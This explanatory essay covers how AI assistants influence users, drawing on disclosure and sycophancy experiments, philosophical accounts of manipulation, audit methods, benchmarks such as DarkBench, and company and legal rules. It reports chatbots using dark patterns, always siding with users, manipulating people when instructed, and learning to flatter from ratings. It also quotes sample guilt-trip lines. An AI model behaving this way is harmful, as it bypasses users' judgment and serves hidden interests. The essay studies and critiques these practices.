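Telling people what the AI is trying to do has a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent AI label, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

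| Notice | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because almost everyone (98% to 99% of every group) already knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more but were not significantly angrier, so they seem to have become more critical without much reactance.

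The notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which would make people suspicious. An honest assistant would have no such instruction, so disclosing its aim might have a smaller effect. The study can't show whether people were right to resist, because some of the arguments may have been good.

Disclosure may be less effective in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people choose a book to keep. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them. When the researchers warned people about the chatbot's promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, a drop that was not statistically significant.

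People may not have connected the label with the chatbot's enthusiasm. After the study, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, even among those who had already seen the labels. Choosing a novel is also a low-stakes decision, so people might pay more attention to a label on a loan or a medicine.

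Warnings about an AI's habits have similar limits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but left them about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The data can't rule out a small benefit, because the plausible range for the warning's effect on how sure people were extends slightly beyond the smallest effect the researchers had decided was worth detecting.

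If an app has something to sell, a useful notice would disclose that interest and the owner's instructions next to the advice. "This app sells running shoes, and its owner has told me to recommend running" is far more informative than "You are talking to an AI". But people would still have to correct for the bias themselves, and they often don't know by how much. Removing the bias is better. For the chatbot in the conflict study, that would mean not always taking the user's side.

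### Formats that leave the judgment to the person

An assistant can present advice in ways that make it easier to reject when it is wrong. Four formats are commonly suggested, and the evidence for them varies.

Asking for the person's view first is one of the best-supported approaches. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing healthy food in which the software limited access to the AI's advice so that people had to think for themselves. This reduced overreliance, but people found it harder work. Asking first also doesn't fully protect people from being misled. Everyone in Danry's own experiment rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and the wrong explanations still changed their minds.

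Stating uncertainty helps people know when to doubt an answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations with different levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust tracked the accuracy of the answers more closely. Their own answers did not improve, however, because most people lacked the knowledge to find a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A statement of doubt is therefore most useful when it includes another source to check, as in "I'm not sure this is safe with your tablets, and a pharmacist can tell you."

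There is less direct evidence for giving both sides. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants offer several perspectives on a conflict, or ask questions instead of agreeing at once, but they did not test either. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped people judge when to hand a task to an AI if they showed where the AI's reasoning differed from the person's. This suggests that the most useful counterargument is often one that addresses what the person already thinks. Assistants should also show how strong each side is, because equally long lists of arguments for and against wearing a bicycle helmet would mislead someone deciding whether to wear one.

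Offering the reason on request keeps the advice short and lets curious people read more. Margondai and colleagues recommend it as a way to protect people's sense of ownership, though their experiment did not include it. But people who trust the advice too much may be the least likely to ask, so the app should always show anything that could change the decision, such as a risk or a sponsor.

Using all four formats in one reply would be as tiring as the eight bullet points. For a low-stakes choice such as a film, one honest reason is enough. Asking first makes more sense when the person knows something important that the assistant doesn't.

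### One recommendation, written twice

Suppose the person with the wedding in three weeks weighs 80 kilograms, has half an hour free on most days, and asks the fitness app whether to run or swim. A reply written to win agreement might be:

"Running is the clear winner for you! It burns calories fast, strengthens your heart, lifts your mood, helps you sleep, builds bone and costs nothing. It's also our most popular activity, and your first session is ready."

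Most of these claims are true, but they don't help much with the choice between running and swimming. Swimming also burns calories, strengthens the heart, and can improve mood and sleep, so those four reasons support both equally. Running's popularity doesn't show that it suits this person. Only the points about bone and cost favour running, and neither is very relevant to a wedding in three weeks. The reply never mentions knees, but it sounds well supported because it gives so many reasons.

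To write a reply that the person can check, the app should first ask what it doesn't know: "How far away is the pool, and have you ever had trouble with your knees?" The person answers that the pool is a 25-minute drive away and that one knee ached a few years ago. The app could then reply:

"I lean towards running, because driving to the pool would use up your half hour. I'm less sure how your knee will cope. If it hurts during or after a short first run, swimming is the better choice, even if you can only go at weekends. Either way, exercise alone probably won't change your weight much by the wedding. Half an hour of easy running burns roughly 300 calories, so losing a kilogram would take about 26 runs."

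This version gives one main reason, which the person can check against their own week. It also says what would make the advice wrong and how to find out cheaply. The last two sentences make running less appealing, but they matter to someone whose goal is to lose weight. The calculation uses the same rule of thumb as before, 7,700 calories per kilogram:

7,700 / 300 ≈ 26

The second reply may well persuade fewer people to run. To find out whether it leads to better decisions, the developer could show each version to a random half of the users who ask this question. A physiotherapist who doesn't know which version each person saw would then judge whether running suited them. The developer would count how many people in each group either took up running when it suited them or turned it down when it didn't. If the true rates were 69% for the first version and 74% for the second, the developer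 would need about 1,270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

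## Checking whether an influence supports autonomy or steers covertly

The second reply about running is easy to check and to turn down. But a company could copy its questions and friendly tone just to sell more running shoes. To tell support from steering, we first need an account of manipulation, and philosophers have offered several.

### Four accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defended this view in 2019, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes their version as especially influential. They count an influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a case that fits this definition well, in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the mood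 of the posts they saw would affect their own mood. Those users had no way to notice or resist the change.

People never know everything that affects them, so a reasonable limit on what the account requires to be visible is that an influence should match what people would ordinarily assume about it. Someone who sees a cholesterol poster in a doctor's waiting room assumes the doctor wants healthier patients. If a drug company paid for the poster to sell pills, the influence is hidden even though the poster is in plain view. Most people will similarly assume that an assistant's recommendation is meant to benefit them.

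Open pressure is a hard case for the account. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does so openly and with an obvious aim, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Defenders can reply that the parent can see the pressure and still weigh the request, so a parent who gives in has acted on a bad reason rather than lost control of the decision. That may be right about the parent. But the same reply would imply that an assistant isn't being manipulative when it openly says, "I worked hard on this plan, and now you're giving up?"

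Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. This covers some influences that are neither hidden nor false. For example, officials might warn that people who don't change their habits will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but it causes alarm about a small increase. Sunstein counts it as mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves many lives.

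The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition of manipulation leaves a lot to judgment. He includes it because otherwise the definition would count a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice as manipulative. He thinks telling people what they lose by wasting energy, instead of what they gain by saving it, is probably not manipulative, because they can still work out the overall effect. People who hear that a risk has tripled could do the same if they looked up the original risk.

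He also raises a kind of case his definition may miss. People don't usually deliberate, or need to, about which foods they find appetising. Someone who uses disgusting pictures to put a friend off a favourite food therefore bypasses no reflection, but the friend may still feel manipulated.

The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford entry, judges an influence by the state of mind it is meant to produce. In 1996 he defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should be on what matters, and emotions should fit the situation. By this definition the assistant's guilt trip is manipulative, because skipping a workout does the software no wrong and gives the user no reason to feel guilty toward it. The definition also allows honest appeals to emotion, such as a picture that makes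 a smoker as afraid of lung cancer as the facts warrant.

Nagging is a problem for this account too. A parent who gives in to the tenth request for a phone may have no false belief or misplaced feeling, only a wish for quiet. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases by treating them as weakness of will, so that pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their better judgment. But giving in can be sensible, for instance if the parent would rather buy the phone than have another month of arguments.

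An influence passes the publicity test if the person using it could defend it openly. Kant proposed a version of the test in 1795, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, and John Rawls revived the idea in the twentieth century. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply it to governments, arguing that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. A government that breaks this rule risks embarrassment and fails to respect the people it governs. An app that secretly ranks gyms by how much they pay would fail the test, because its owner would hardly want to defend the ranking to users.

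However, a company that isn't ashamed of manipulating users can pass the test too easily. Its owner might willingly tell a conference that guilt-tripping messages bring people back. The test also applies to policies, so a company could defend its use of defaults in general while users overlook a particular one. Some philosophers reject the broader principle behind the test, that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think an act can sometimes be right only if it stays secret. *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the principle in reply to them.

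The table shows how each account would probably classify four things the fitness app might do.

| Influence | Hidden? | Too little reflection? | Faulty belief or emotion? | Hard to defend publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking gyms by secret payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I worked hard on this plan, and now you're giving up?" | No | Yes | Yes | Not for every owner |
| An accurate photograph of a gallstone operation | No | Arguably | No, if the fear fits the risk | No |
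| Secretly timing workout offers for when a person who wants to exercise is most likely to say yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |

Since the accounts disagree about everything except the first case, an assistant needs more than one check.

Sunstein also counts an influence as manipulation only if someone intends it. This fits AI poorly, because an assistant trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter or alarm people without anyone intending it. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, handles such cases better. It defines manipulators as those who influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to the people they influence. A company that chooses its wording purely by how many people accept would count as a manipulator, even if nobody there wants to mislead anyone.

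Designers sometimes defend their choices by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable, since one gym has to come first in a list. The Stanford entry compares this to a crowded subway train, where passengers are bound to bump into each other but aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

### When autonomy support is a sales technique

Autonomy support can look like just another way to get people to comply, since many experiments on it count how many people persist or agree. Researchers have "conveyed choice" to students who had only one task, raised people's interest with choices as trivial as the colour of a pen, and made people less defiant with sympathy and gentle wording. A salesperson could do the same by offering Monday or Tuesday but never "no", mentioning how hard it must be, and waiting for the resistance to fade. This may be worse than open pressure, which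 people can at least recognise.

By definition, autonomy support requires honest reasons and real choices, so the salesperson is only imitating it. The definition doesn't help anyone tell the two apart, but it does help to watch what happens when the person has a good reason to refuse. A supportive assistant will change its advice or drop the subject, while an assistant that uses the same words as a technique will try another way to get a yes.

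| Move | As a technique | As support | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a choice | "Would you like to start on Monday or Tuesday?" | "You could start now, start after the wedding, or skip the plan." | Whether the options differ in ways the person cares about, and whether one of them is "no" |
| Showing sympathy | "I know evenings are hard. Let's get you started!" | "If evenings are hard, would a ten-minute plan suit you better?" | Whether the advice changes with the person's situation |
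| Saying "it's up to you" | The app asks again the next day. | The app stops asking. | What happens after a refusal |

A developer can also test whether sympathy helps people judge a plan. Suppose sympathy raises acceptance from 50% to 60% among people whom the plan suits. If it also raises acceptance from 20% to 30% among people whom the plan would harm, it is pushing people to accept the plan whether or not it suits them, even if the developer didn't intend that. If acceptance in the second group stays the same or falls, the sympathy may be helping people say what they need.

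This kind of test matters because a company can turn autonomy support into a persuasion technique using only honest messages. If it tests 50 friendly messages and keeps the one that gets the most acceptances, it has selected for whatever makes people agree, which may have little to do with whether they should agree.

### Five checks

The first check is whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed. The developer writes down its aim and method in one sentence, such as "We show this gym first because it pays us", and finds out whether people who read it still follow the suggestion. Passing this check isn't enough, because disclosing a guilt trip doesn't make it acceptable. Sunstein argues that consent can justify manipulation but transparency alone cannot. For example, a person consents to an app nagging them about training by asking for it, not merely by seeing a notice about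 it.

The reason the assistant gives for its advice should also be its actual reason, which the developer can test in the same way as the reason for a refusal. Suppose the app says it recommends running because running needs no travel, but its instructions also mention a commission on shoes. If it recommends running in 140 of 200 replies when the instructions include the line about the commission, but in only 90 when that line is removed, travel is at best part of the reason.

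Refusing should be easy. If accepting a plan takes one tap and refusing it takes four, some people will accept to save time. Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for making an action harder than necessary in order to discourage it. Developers can count taps and seconds, but they should also look for anything that makes people feel bad about refusing, such as a button labelled "No, I don't care about my health".

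Another check is whether people would endorse the influence later. Sunstein writes that manipulation often leaves people feeling justifiably betrayed once they find out. The developer could describe the influence to a sample of users a week later and ask how they feel about it. The question has to cover the method as well as the result, because someone can love a car they were manipulated into buying.

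Even sincere endorsement doesn't fully settle whether an influence was acceptable. The Stanford entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, which supports the decision she made for herself. She may well be grateful, but helping her openly would still have been better if that would have worked.

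Finally, the developer should ask whose interest the influence serves. Sunstein considers manipulation more ethically objectionable when manipulators serve themselves and succeed in bypassing people's judgment. An owner's profit is a reason to apply the other checks more strictly and to have someone with no stake in the sales carry them out. It doesn't prove that the advice is bad, since a shoe shop can give a runner good advice and still profit from the sale.

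An influence that uses a false reason should fail even if it passes every other check. The other checks are matters of degree. Requiring an extra tap to decline a free workout is a minor fault, but requiring one to decline a yearly subscription could cost people money they never meant to spend.

### A worked audit

Suppose an app suggests a paid coaching plan without disclosing that it earns money from the plan. To test whether users would still follow the suggestion if they knew, the developer randomly assigns 2,000 users to two equal groups. The first group sees only the suggestion, and 60% follow it. The second group also sees a notice explaining that the app earns money from the plan, and 45% follow the suggestion. The notice therefore lowers acceptance by 15 percentage points.

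That understates the effect of knowing about the payment, because many people don't take in such notices. Suppose a short quiz shows that half of the second group understood it, that nobody in the first group knew about the payment, and that the notice had no effect on people who didn't understand it. The whole drop must then come from half of the group:

15 / 0.5 = 30 points

Assuming the people who understood would otherwise have followed at the average rate of 60%, only 30% of them did. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the overall drop runs from about 11 to 19 points, which puts the effect among those who understood between about 21 and 39 points.

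The estimate depends on the assumptions. If the notice also put off people who had not understood it, by 5 points, part of the drop belongs to them:

(15 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 25 points

If 20% of the first group had already worked out that the app earned money from the plan, the notice increased understanding by only 30 percentage points, so the effect on the people it informed would be larger:

15 / (0.5 − 0.2) = 50 points

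A third group that sees no suggestion would show how much effect the suggestion has. If 40% of this group buy the plan anyway, the covert suggestion adds 20 percentage points and the disclosed one only 5, so three-quarters of the covert suggestion's effect depended on people not knowing about the payment. The 30% among those who understood is also below 40%, which suggests that some of them turned down a plan they would otherwise have bought. The developer would have to ask them why. They may have been annoyed, or they may have decided that a company with something to sell was a poor judge of what they needed.

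If acceptance had stayed at 60% in both groups, that would not have shown that the suggestion was harmless. Perhaps few people understood the notice. If only 10% had, a 30-point drop among them would lower acceptance by just 3 points overall, and the developer would need about 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that. The covert suggestion may also have had no effect for the notice to remove, or the notice may have acted as a second nudge that offset the drop.

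A null result is informative only if most people understood the notice and the estimate is precise. If 80% understood and the developer can rule out an overall drop of more than 2 points, then the average drop among those who understood is at most 2.5 points (2 / 0.8), under the same assumptions as before.

Michaelsen adds that if disclosure made people strongly object to nudges, the many existing experiments would probably have shown it, though most involved low stakes. Michaelsen also proposes methods that don't rely on a message, such as letting people experience several arrangements of the same choice. The app could show users the same list of plans with and without the paid one at the top.

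### What researchers have measured so far

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured parts of this directly. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other models check the replies for six "dark patterns", features that work against the user. These patterns appeared in 48% of replies on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The most common was "sneaking", such as changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it, which appeared in 79% of the relevant conversations. Flattery and excessive agreement appeared in only 13%.

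These figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter dark patterns, because the researchers designed the prompts to elicit such patterns, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. One of the six categories was harmful content, which a model can produce without steering the user.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead tests for six kinds of supportive behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Language models helped write the test messages and graded the replies. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the highest total support for users' agency but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a model can score well in total and still do badly on the problem a buyer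 cares about.

Both benchmarks assess what a model writes but not how it affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, measured both in an experiment with more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It tested a model's influence on their beliefs and behaviour in health, finance and public policy. The model could change both when instructed to manipulate people, but using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful. A developer who counts suspicious sentences could therefore overlook an assistant that uses few of them but still influences people strongly.

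The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations by whether they could distort the user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality. The table gives the rates of severe cases per million conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases | Per million conversations |
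|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

In an example of the last kind, a user sends a partner a message that Claude wrote, word for word, without considering whether it says what the user means. The researchers measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't see what happened afterwards. They also used an Anthropic model to judge Anthropic's own product. Still, this is much better evidence about everyday use than prompts designed to cause trouble.

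Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than others. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments or sent messages they didn't stand behind. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. This supports asking people later whether they endorse an influence, but also shows why their answers are unreliable if nobody has told them the truth in the meantime.

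### What companies and the law forbid

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. The constitution forbids persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Under its version of the publicity test, if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

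OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. This rule leaves open how far a model may promote the agenda of its operator, the business that deploys it. Anthropic forbids operators to turn Claude against users, for example through false urgency or threats, but also asks Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. Promoting an operator's own running shoes could fall under either rule.

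Both documents also govern only the model's behaviour. The owner of the fitness app can still use ordinary software to tick a box, sort a list or time a notification.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
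- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can therefore break the rule by distorting people's behaviour, even if it didn't aim to. But the word "purposefully" makes the ban harder to apply to a model that learned manipulative techniques from users' ratings.

The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most of the cases discussed here. If the fitness app used invented medical claims to push a crash diet on someone with an eating disorder, it might well break the law. If it secretly ranked gyms by payment, it would deceive people, but choosing a slightly worse gym is unlikely to count as significant harm. Consumer law may still forbid the ranking. Covert steering that benefits people also falls outside the ban, although it bypasses their judgment just as much.

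Sunstein (2025) makes a case for such a narrow rule in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*. He argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a general legal right could be too vague and forbid too much, so he recommends starting with the most egregious practices. That leaves the guilt trip and the ticked box largely to other laws and companies' own checks.
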